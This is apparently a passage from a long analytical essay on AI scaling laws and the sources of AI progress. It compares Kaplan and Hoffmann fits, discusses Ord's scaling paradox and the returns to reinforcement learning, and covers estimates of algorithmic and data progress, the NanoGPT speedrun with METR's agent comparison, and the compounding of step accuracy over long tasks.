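| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | the removable loss | 0.154 | about 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected | the removable loss | 0.178 | about 49 times |

The top two rows differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, mostly because Kaplan's is for halving the total loss and Hoffmann's is for halving only the removable part. A model with a loss of 3.0 and a floor of 1.7 has a removable loss of 1.3. Halving that brings the total to 2.35, a drop of 22%, which takes about 130 times the compute with Kaplan's exponent and about 90 times with Hoffmann's published exponent. The two teams used different text and different tokens, so their losses aren't strictly comparable,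 but the laws roughly agree over this range. Kaplan's factor of a million is for cutting the loss from 3.0 to 1.5. In Hoffmann's formula, no amount of compute can do that, because 1.5 is below the floor.

The laws give different predictions near the floor. Hoffmann's team tested its formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected fit puts Chinchilla's loss at about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is removable. Multiplying its compute by 49 would halve that 0.16 and lower the total loss by 4%, whereas Kaplan's formula would give an 18% reduction. Adding a floor therefore makes the predicted gains smaller when measured in total loss, but much larger when measured in removable loss.

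Removable loss seems the better measure, because the rest of the loss comes from unpredictability in the text itself, and failing to predict that doesn't make a model less capable. Kaplan and colleagues similarly suggested that the distance from the floor might be the more meaningful metric, and that even a small decrease in it could represent a significant improvement in quality. But neither measure shows how much a user benefits when it halves, and small cuts in error may matter more than they appear to if they compound over long tasks.

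Returns still diminish when progress is measured by removable loss. Each halving takes about 49 times the compute, so three halvings take about 49³, or 118,000, times as much. The million-fold figure is less reliable, at least as a description of how much compute the next noticeable improvement will take.

### A ceiling that developers have already passed

One performance ceiling derived from scaling laws has already failed to hold. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models; with ten times the compute, a model would be about 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times as much text. With text growing so slowly, their formulas eventually contradict each other, because the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. The contradiction appears at around 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and they conjectured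 that transformers would reach their best possible performance at about that point.

GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the estimate that Ord cites, or over twenty times the ceiling. The ceiling did not hold because it was based on wrong advice. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for the learning rate, which is how far each training step adjusts the model, regardless of how much text a model was trained on. This made shorter runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. Many of the team's models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

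Hoffmann and colleagues matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each training run, included larger models, and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, more than seven points above Gopher.

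The new recipe also needs far more data. With a hundred times the compute, Kaplan's rule calls for about 3.5 times as much text and Hoffmann's for ten times. This is one reason later arguments that scaling is near its end rely so heavily on a shortage of good text.

### Ord's scaling paradox

Ord's Forethought essay inverts Kaplan's exponents to make them easier to grasp. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the model size as the 13th. Computer scientists often treat a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but they rarely encounter powers above three in practice.

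The 20th power depends on leaving out the floor, the loss that more compute cannot remove. If accuracy is instead defined as one divided by the removable loss, the corrected fit gives a power of about 5.6. That is still well above three, so Ord's argument keeps much of its force, but the compute required rises much more slowly with accuracy.

On a chart with two logarithmic axes, Hoffmann's line of best results bends, with the loss falling more slowly as compute grows. Ord concludes that, if anything, improving quality takes even more compute than a power law implies. This is true of the total loss, but any curve with a floor bends like this, even when the part above the floor follows a perfect power law. The bend therefore can't establish that this part scales worse than a power law. It may still do so, because Hoffmann and colleagues mention some curvature in their results that they did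 not model.

According to Ord's essay, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord grants that each leap was very perceptible, but adds that in any other part of life people would hope for a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources. On the corrected fit, 70 times the compute, spent in the best way, slightly more than halves the removable loss. Users therefore experienced roughly a halving of the removable loss as a new generation of GPT.

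Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result to about a third every year. He points out that this reduces the compute for every step on the curve by the same factor, so the curve stays as steep as before. That is a fair account of most past progress, but the exponents could change. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to find training methods that raise them. If α and β both rose to 0.5, halving the removable loss would take 16 times the compute instead of 49. Ord allows for such a change. He reasons that people learn to think without reading an entire internet of text, so a more efficient way of learning must exist, and whoever finds it could use it in the data centres that the industry has already built for current methods.

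Ord then asks why Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, found such poor returns so exciting. His answer is that a big company could still afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the result might be a system that could replace more than half of all human labour. Revenue may also rise much faster than accuracy does. If so, the revenue from each generation of models can fund the next until power, chips or data run out. This seems the right way to resolve the paradox, but it moves the dispute from scaling laws to economics. The exponent determines how much the next gain costs, but whether the gain is worth that much depends on revenue and budgets.

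### Charts of thinking time, and reinforcement learning

Since late 2024, developers have put more of their compute into reinforcement learning after the main training run (pretraining) and into letting models reason at length before they answer. In *The Scaling Series*, a set of essays about the cost of AI progress, Ord argues that both face diminishing returns and that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pretraining.

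OpenAI promoted its early reasoning models, o1 and o3, with logarithmic charts of accuracy against inference compute, the kind that Ord warns about. He considers the poor returns they show characteristic of brute force, and he found little evidence in them that o3 improved on o1. The newer model is better if it scores higher at equal spending, but if it scores higher only with more spending, the extra compute may explain the gain.

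Diminishing returns are also a bigger problem for inference than for training. A developer pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for inference with every answer. If an answer takes 100 times the compute, attracting more customers does not lower the cost of each answer.

In pre-training, where a model learns to predict the next token, every token provides feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single mark, right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that switching to reinforcement learning reduces the amount a model could learn per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. This estimate covers only the quantity of information, and some bits are more useful than others. Learning that a proof works may improve a model's reasoning more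 than learning the next word of a random web page, but the bits would have to be far more useful to make up for a reduction that large.

Reinforcement learning still looked cheap during its one-off catch-up, because developers could scale it up ten- or a hundredfold before the total cost of training doubled.

Ord also tries to separate what the models learned through reinforcement learning from what they gained by thinking for longer. In his main example, the training raised the score noticeably even when answers stayed the same length. It also let the model make good use of answers about 30 times as long, which accounted for much more of the improvement. He infers that future gains will come more from inference, that compute will bring less progress than many people assumed, and that timelines for advanced AI should be longer.

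One reader of Ord's argument raised a reasonable doubt, citing newer experiments by Khatri and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues. In those experiments, the returns to reinforcement learning depend heavily on the training recipe and do not follow a simple power law, so curves from the earliest reasoning models could be a poor guide to later ones. Another reader asked whether the papers gave figures for how much better the new recipes scale than Ord had assumed, and the reply contained none. Without such figures, the objection makes Ord's conclusion less certain but doesn't reverse it.

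The time-horizon chart shows the best result a model achieved, but not what the model cost to run. By Ord's figures, models now have about 4,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. If every parameter were used for every token, they would perform about 400 million times as many operations per task. From GPT-2 to GPT-5, the 50% time horizon grew only about 5,000-fold.

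Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and both chips and methods have become far more efficient, so the cost in dollars has grown much less than the number of operations. Ord finds it plausible that the cost has still grown exponentially. If it has grown more slowly than the time horizon, AI is getting cheaper relative to the people who could do the same tasks. If it has grown faster, part of the trend reflects rising spending, and the chart increasingly shows what AI can do regardless of cost.

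### Did larger models fall short of the curve?

Returns to scale have diminished for as long as anyone has measured them, so the fact that they are diminishing now is not new. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a short note by the essayist Gwern, says the phrase really means results worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws. Developers can test for this by training a series of small models, extending their loss curve to a much larger budget, then training the large model and checking whether its loss lies above the curve.

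*Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) summarised for TIME the reports of a slowdown that circulated in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's unreleased model Orion had failed to meet expectations in internal tests. Days later, Reuters and Bloomberg reported diminishing returns at several leading companies. Sutskever, who had once believed strongly in scaling, now thought that the gains from bigger models had plateaued. Marcus declared that the field had hit a wall, and Altman replied on X that there was no wall.

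Most of this is irrelevant by Gwern's standard, because it compares the models with people's hopes, and a model can disappoint people and still fall exactly on the scaling curve. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Booth that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have had extremely high expectations, such as a model that could already write a PhD thesis.

Two people in the article did address the right question. Marcus said that companies had based predictions on what they took to be mathematical laws and that their systems were not meeting those predictions. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had seen no "deviations from scaling laws". The two statements contradict each other, and neither came with a measured or predicted loss. All sides also had something at stake. Amodei had said that Anthropic would have "failed deeply" if it could not produce more powerful models,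 while Sutskever had just founded a company that had less compute than its rivals and would benefit if scale mattered less.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Ord describes it as another tenfold increase in pre-training compute and says OpenAI then quietly retired it. Under any power law, the number of times the removable loss halves is proportional to the logarithm of compute, so a tenfold increase produces only 54% as many halvings as the 70-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If Ord's figure is right, GPT-4.5 should have felt like about half of that jump, whatever the exponent. Users who expected a full generation's improvement would have been disappointed even if the model had matched the curve exactly.

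So the public evidence from 2024 neither shows nor rules out that returns fell below the curve, since only the companies know the losses. A shortage of good text could raise losses above the predictions, because the formulas assume fresh data. Ord is more careful than Marcus. He thinks the laws may well still hold but that developers can no longer exploit them by rapidly scaling up pre-training. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, one of the researchers who corrected Hoffmann's fit, told Booth that every tenfold increase in scale requires new innovations, but that this need not slow AI progress overall.

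Within fifteen months of the November reports, the best 50% time horizon rose from well under an hour to about twelve hours, which counts against the prediction of a wall. Much of this progress came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so it does not show that pre-training was still on its old curve. It does show that AI progress can continue when one input stalls. It is also unclear whether the stall in pre-training lasted. Todd suggested an unusually large increase in training compute as one possible explanation for the strength of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

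### Small models that overtake large ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker makes a different argument against faith in scale. Her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* emphasises how often small models now outperform much larger ones. In a recent example from Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B performs about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The report credits better data and better post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning.

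Hoffmann's formula helps to show what is surprising about this. With the corrected values, a model with 32 billion parameters would keep about 0.11 of removable loss however much text it read, because of its size alone. For a model 90 times larger, that part would be about 0.02. If both developers had used the same methods, the small model could never have caught up on loss. It must have made up the difference with better methods, or the benchmarks in question must not register it. (Hoffmann's formula also describes networks that use all their parameters on every token, so it may flatter the very largest recent models.)

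Such cases are strong evidence against judging a model by its size, but weaker evidence about the cost of new gains at the frontier, because the small model usually arrives later and can use what developers of large models have learned. A small model that reaches last year's best score for a fraction of the price shows that the gain became cheaper after someone had paid full price for it. That still makes the next giant training run harder for a company to justify, since it has less time to earn the money back. Companies have kept spending anyway. Stanford HAI finds that reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, while training compute has continued to rise.

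Hooker also sat on the 12-person panel behind the latest report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that assesses the field every five years. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) describes the panel's findings, which it published in November 2026. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but warns that developers are running out of fresh, good data and that compute for the largest models has become too expensive. It expects progress to come now from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer. It also concludes that AI "is not yet paying its way".

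The headline is bleaker than the report's own takeaways, which *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces. The panel writes that scaling is running into data and compute constraints, which is shifting the frontier toward reasoning. It also calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects the next five to be just as surprising if that pace continues. In Gwern's terms, the panel is concerned that developers may be unable to afford the next stretch of the predicted curve or find enough data for it. It does not claim that models have fallen below the curve. If Ord is right about reinforcement learning and inference, the reasoning models that the panel expects to take over will also have steeply rising costs.

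## The case that progress comes from growing human effort

A scaling law describes how performance improves with more compute when the training method stays the same. But people keep changing the method, and a third view of AI progress emphasizes their work. On this view, a smooth curve combines many separate improvements that people had to find, and keeping up a steady pace has taken more and more people. If so, time horizons have been doubling partly because the workforce and its budget have grown, and the doubling should slow when they stop growing.

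### Research productivity and Moore's law

The best-known evidence for this view comes from economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

The effective number of researchers is an industry's research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so spending on equipment counts as extra researchers. Research productivity is growth per effective researcher.

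Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling everywhere they looked. Their clearest example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Because the growth rate held steady, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or about 7% a year over some four decades.

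Economists often describe this pattern with the equation

growth rate of A = R·A^(−β),

where A is the level of the technology, R is research effort and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a constant staff produces exponential growth indefinitely. If β is positive, the staff has to keep growing. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, so an 18-fold increase in researchers works out at about 15% more for each doubling than for the one before, which makes β about 0.2. With a constant staff, each doubling would take about four times as long after ten more of them. A fast-growing industry can easily afford 15% more researchers per doubling, so the chart gave little sign of the rising cost.

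Repeating the calculation for AI requires knowing how fast methods improve and how much effort goes into improving them. The first is hard to measure because better methods usually arrive together with more compute, and the second because the leading developers say little about how many people work on what.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year. The name is slightly misleading because most estimates also include gains from better training data. For this reason, Anson Ho, who led *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, prefers the term "software progress" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

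In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues estimated this rate from the capability scale behind the ECI. They assumed that

C = k·ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability and F its training compute. The slope k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k they needed models of several sizes that shared a training recipe, and they had enough data for three families, all from Meta. They then worked out b for the leading models and measured how much it rose each year, Δb. The yearly saving in compute is exp(Δb/k). With their averages, k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, it comes to about 6 times a year.

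| Family used to find k | k | Δb per year | Yearly saving in compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times (7 to 50) |

When k is small, extra compute explains less of the improvement, so the formula attributes more of it to methods. Small differences in k change the estimate a lot because k appears inside an exponential. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their range runs from 1 to 50 times a year. Their central estimate implies that the best models would have improved at about half their actual pace if training compute had not grown.

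The figure of about 3 times a year comes from an earlier study that Ho led in 2024. His team fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language models and estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Parker Whitfill pointed out that the study assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, when some clearly had better ones. Ho calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of his estimate.

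A simpler approach is to pick a benchmark score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. The line often rests on only a handful of points, and one such fit implied 30,000-fold progress a year. The error bars on the pre-training estimates that Epoch AI collected range from 1.1- to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess for all of training, including post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2- and 50-fold. As a check, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both used the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, which suggests a rate of 2- to 5-fold a year.

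Methods therefore seem to be improving quickly, probably severalfold each year. That estimate is too vague for calculating research productivity in AI as a whole, even if someone had counted the researchers.

### Hundreds of small improvements, or two large ones

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models have fairly similar designs.

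Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. They trained small transformers with newer and older versions of each component, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters at each training step), and measured the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer versions reduced that compute by less than a factor of two.

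The savings also overlapped. Multiplied together, the individual savings, including the one from switching to the transformer, would have come to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes combined saved a factor of only 7.9. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, brought the total to about 76 and left a gap of about 290-fold.

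Gundlach and colleagues think most of the gap comes from testing small models. They distinguish scale-invariant improvements, which save the same factor of compute at every budget, from scale-dependent ones, which save a larger factor as the budget grows. Raising the exponent of the scaling law, for example, is a scale-dependent improvement. If removable loss falls with compute C as C^(−p) under the old method and C^(−q) under the new one, with q larger than p, the saving grows as C^(1 − p/q). With invented values of p = 0.08 and q = 0.10, every hundredfold increase in compute makes the saving 2.5 times larger.

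They found that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, the neural networks commonly used for language before transformers, grows with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a removable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The second scale-dependent improvement they found was the switch from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data to Hoffmann's, because following the wrong rule wastes more compute as the budget grows. The table gives the savings they extrapolated for a typical notable model of 2023, trained with about 10²² operations.

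| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times |
| Scale-invariant improvements together | 2.6 times |
| Total | 3,360 times |

The total is only 15% of 22,000, but progress of this kind multiplies, so it makes more sense to count doublings. By that count, they recovered 11.7 of 14.4 doublings. Better data or many smaller innovations might explain the remaining factor of 6.5.

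The result depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the largest number in the table comes from extending a fitted line by about five orders of magnitude. An earlier version of the paper had a total of 6,930, about twice the current total.

The finding, if roughly right, counts against the view that progress consists of many small discoveries. Two changes account for 88% of the recovered gain (in doublings), and their efficiency gains kept growing because developers bought more compute, without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. The series' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer, which is a growth rate of zero. Earlier studies may therefore have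 measured some growth in compute as steady algorithmic progress.

However, besides saving compute, researchers also keep large training runs from failing, spread them over thousands of chips and fit them into memory. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their measure omits many of these advances. Such work has little visible effect in tests on small models, but developers could not have trained at today's scale without it. The gains from the two large improvements may therefore have depended on many small ones.

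### What 82 speed records cost

The NanoGPT speedrun is a rare case with data on both the improvements and some of the labour behind them. In this public contest, people train a language model of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. The text and the hardware, eight Nvidia H100 chips, stay the same, so progress must come from changes to the method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, a 33-fold speed-up.

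The first 77 records made training 31 times faster, and METR (2026) sorted them by where each idea came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work another 3.0 times, and original inventions another 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, the Muon optimizer, which developers later used in large models such as Kimi K2. A third of the later records were inventions, because contestants had caught up with published research and increasingly had to invent new techniques themselves.

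In a later analysis, METR (2026) estimated how much work the records took. It interviewed two prolific contestants, who had spent about 142 hours on six records with a combined speed-up of 9.8%. It also used a language model to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it, then scaled those estimates up by 58% to match the interviews. By this estimate, each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. All 82 records took about 1,650 hours, worth about $250,000.

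Most of that time went into ideas that failed, though METR doesn't give an exact share. One record, a 0.7% speed-up, took a contestant about 25 hours, around 20 of them spent on exploration that mostly led nowhere. Another, a 3.1% speed-up, took three days of trying about 30 ideas, most of which didn't work. None of the failures appear on the leaderboard, which is one way a smooth curve can hide how much effort went into it.

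Even 1,650 hours is probably too low. It leaves out the research behind the techniques that contestants borrowed, as well as about 500 hours that one contestant spent over a year thinking about the contest and discussing it with others. Those hours alone would raise the total by 30%.

Whether the speedrun supports Bloom and colleagues depends on where the comparison starts. A 1% speed-up cost about $200 before the 19th record and $2,500 afterwards. Much of that increase came from switching from borrowed techniques to new inventions, which take about eight times as much effort per 1%. From that record on, the cost stayed roughly flat while training time fell from about three minutes to a minute and a half, which implies a β of about zero. METR found this surprising and doubts it would hold over a wider range.

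A constant number of hours per 1% gain over one doubling of speed is weak evidence against the idea that improvements get harder to find. If β were 0.2, as it was for chips, one doubling would raise the hours per 1% by only 15%. The estimates of hours are far too rough to detect that increase. For example, the language model estimated about 7 hours for a record that had taken its author 40.

### What AI agents achieved from the same starting point

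METR also had AI agents work on the speedrun alone, to compare what they achieved with what people would have achieved for the same money. It measured the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would produce the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

The agents started from the 78th record, with a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each had five days, access to 32 chips, and up to $10,000 to spend on running the AI model and on experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR re-ran the results. The other agents had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The table shows how the horizons of the best two depend on the assumed cost of human work.

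| Agent | Confirmed speed-up | Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $2,500 per 1% | $10,000 per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

At METR's main estimate of $2,500, $10,000 of human labour would buy a speed-up of about 4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, while the human figure excludes chips. But the contestants spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 each on chips over all their records. METR also thinks a cheaper set-up would not have raised the agents' final speed-up much.

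The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and estimated that about 70% of the ideas were good enough to accept, though these accounted for only 50 to 60% of the speed-up. Some of the changes he rejected worked only for the contest's exact target loss. He especially liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads its data, but called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mainly different combinations of a few settings.

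Earlier, four official records had each been credited to a person and an AI agent. One of those agents discovered that the code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contestant had noticed. METR found all four contributions fairly shallow, but not clearly shallower than recent human ones. Nobody outside the teams knows how much the people guided the agents or how many attempts failed.

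So people supplied nearly all of the progress in this contest up to the spring of 2026. The agents' results are already somewhat out of date because METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes. The results also don't show how much a person working with an agent could do, which matters more for estimating how much AI speeds up research today.

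### The people behind the data

The speedrun fixes the training text, so it leaves out work on improving the data, which may matter more than changes to the model. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea on a small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. They then trained models with different combinations of recipe and text and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent.

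Patel and Han acknowledge that experiments on small models may overstate the value of good data, because small models have little capacity to spare for bad text. Gundlach raises a different objection in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. GPT-2's developers trained it on the same small dataset many times over, and they could have done much better with more text of the same quality. He suspects that better quality alone, with the amount of text held fixed, saved a factor of 2 to 4 over the period. In his view, how developers used their data mattered more than the data itself. Either way, people had to work out which text to use and how to use it.

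Most of the collections in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same public copy of the web and don't include the material that developers pay people to make. Some of these people label data, for example by choosing the better of two answers. Others, such as lawyers and programmers, write model answers for training. Developers also buy environments for reinforcement learning. People have to design these simulated tasks and make sure that a model can't fool the checking program.

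Developers now spend heavily on human-made training data. Surge AI, which supplies it, had revenue of over $1 billion as of August 2025, according to Epoch AI, which also puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's data-related costs in the billions. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $1 billion would pay for about 6.7 million hours, or some 3,300 people working full time for a year. At $30 an hour, it would pay for nearly 17,000 people. The true numbers at either wage are lower, because part of Surge AI's revenue goes to overheads and profit. Even so, Surge AI probably accounts for at least a thousand times as many hours of work as all 82 speedrun records.

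Spending on this scale fits the view that progress depends on growing human effort, but it does not establish that research productivity is falling. Showing that would require several years of spending figures and a measure of how much each year's data improved the models. Models now also produce some of the data. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher, and people did not have to repeat the work of making the teacher's data.

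Some people think the need for human data will prevent very fast progress, because AI systems would need millions of recorded examples of every job, and collecting them could take years or decades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow such progress but probably not stop it from accelerating.

### The Bitter Lesson

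The best-known case against relying on human ingenuity is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing compute have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers repeatedly put their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helped at first and was satisfying, but progress eventually levelled off, and a simpler method with much more compute overtook theirs.

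Sutton's first example is chess. Many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. He describes a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recommends search and learning, the two methods he thinks can keep improving as compute grows.

Gundlach and colleagues' results fit the lesson well. The transformer contains no special knowledge of grammar or facts, and its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. Most of the cleverer refinements reduced the compute needed by a small, constant factor. However, Gundlach concedes in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that his team chose to study improvements that had proved historically important, which favours those that work well at scale. The speedrun also offers some support, because its founder, Keller Jordan,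 has said that some of the winning tricks probably won't work on larger models, although Muon is an exception.

Sutton's argument conflicts with this case much less than it appears to, because he objects to building human knowledge into a system, not to human labour on it. He does not claim that general methods arise without researchers or that large training runs work without engineers. His argument also relies on compute getting steadily cheaper, a trend that has needed 18 times as many researchers to sustain. A developer who follows his advice and waits for better chips still depends on growing human effort in the chip industry.

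The two views do conflict over expert-written data. Answers that a doctor writes for a model to learn from are human knowledge, even though nobody programs them in. By Sutton's reasoning, training on them should bring quick gains, but systems that learn more from their own experience should eventually do better. Reinforcement-learning environments are a compromise, since people design the task and its checker but the model finds its own solution. If developers can soon generate good environments automatically, the billions they now spend on human-made data will look like another of the short-lived successes Sutton described. The human-effort view will look stronger if they have to pay more experts for every new skill.

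If research staff stopped growing while compute continued to increase, progress would probably continue fairly well if Sutton is right, but would slow if the human-effort view is right. Past progress can't cleanly test this, because AI developers have increased both at once. The speedrun is the closest example of the reverse case, in which people keep working on fixed hardware, and they still made training 33 times faster. But much of that speed-up came from techniques that other researchers had already developed, often with far more compute than the speedrun's eight chips.

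## Whether small gains in accuracy compound over long tasks

Scaling laws imply ever smaller gains in accuracy, yet time horizons keep doubling. One proposed explanation is that small gains compound over a long task. If a model gets 99% of its steps right, an improvement of less than one percentage point can raise the number of steps it completes in a row from dozens to thousands.

### From step accuracy to task length

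Suppose that a task has n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and that a single error ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to a target success rate s and solving for n gives the longest task that the model completes at that rate:

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Step accuracy | Gain in percentage points | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
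|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 9 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, −ln(p) is almost equal to the error rate, 1 − p. Task length at 50% success is therefore about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth increases that length about tenfold. Raising accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only a hundredth as many percentage points as raising it from 90% to 99%, but both multiply task length by about ten.

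People usually cite pⁿ to show that even a small error rate ruins a long enough task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use it to show that shrinking gains in step accuracy can keep doubling the length of task a model can complete. If the 50% horizon doubles at regular intervals from one step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, step accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Progress would seem to slow if only accuracy were measured. They suggest that benchmarks made of short questions give this false impression.

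This is a good reply to people who infer small practical gains from small gains in accuracy, but it doesn't change how quickly returns to compute diminish. Under the formula, task length doubles each time the error rate halves, so progress depends on the compute needed for each halving. If step errors fell in proportion to removable loss, which nobody has established, each doubling of length would take about 49 times the compute under the corrected scaling law.

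### An experiment with the knowledge and the plan supplied

Models that solve hard problems sometimes fail on longer versions of simple ones, and some researchers take this as evidence that the models can't reason. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models could reason but made mistakes in carrying out the steps. They designed a task that requires no knowledge or planning, so any failure must come from execution.

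The model is given a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task thus provides both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the words).

In the first experiment, four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family (4 to 32 billion parameters) and three from Google's Gemma 3 family (4 to 27 billion) had to answer directly, without reasoning first. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was completing fewer than half of its tasks within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall below half. Doing so by turn 15 implies an average accuracy of about 95% at most, so accuracy must have dropped as the task went on. The formula's assumption of constant accuracy therefore did not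 hold in the paper that made the formula well known, and the formula overestimated how long a task the models could complete.

Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the smaller ones could already do each step. Extra parameters seem to have made the models more reliable without adding knowledge that the task required. A majority vote over several answers from one model did not have the same effect. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the benefit of size was diminishing, but each model family had at most four sizes, too few to fit a scaling law or rule out diminishing returns.

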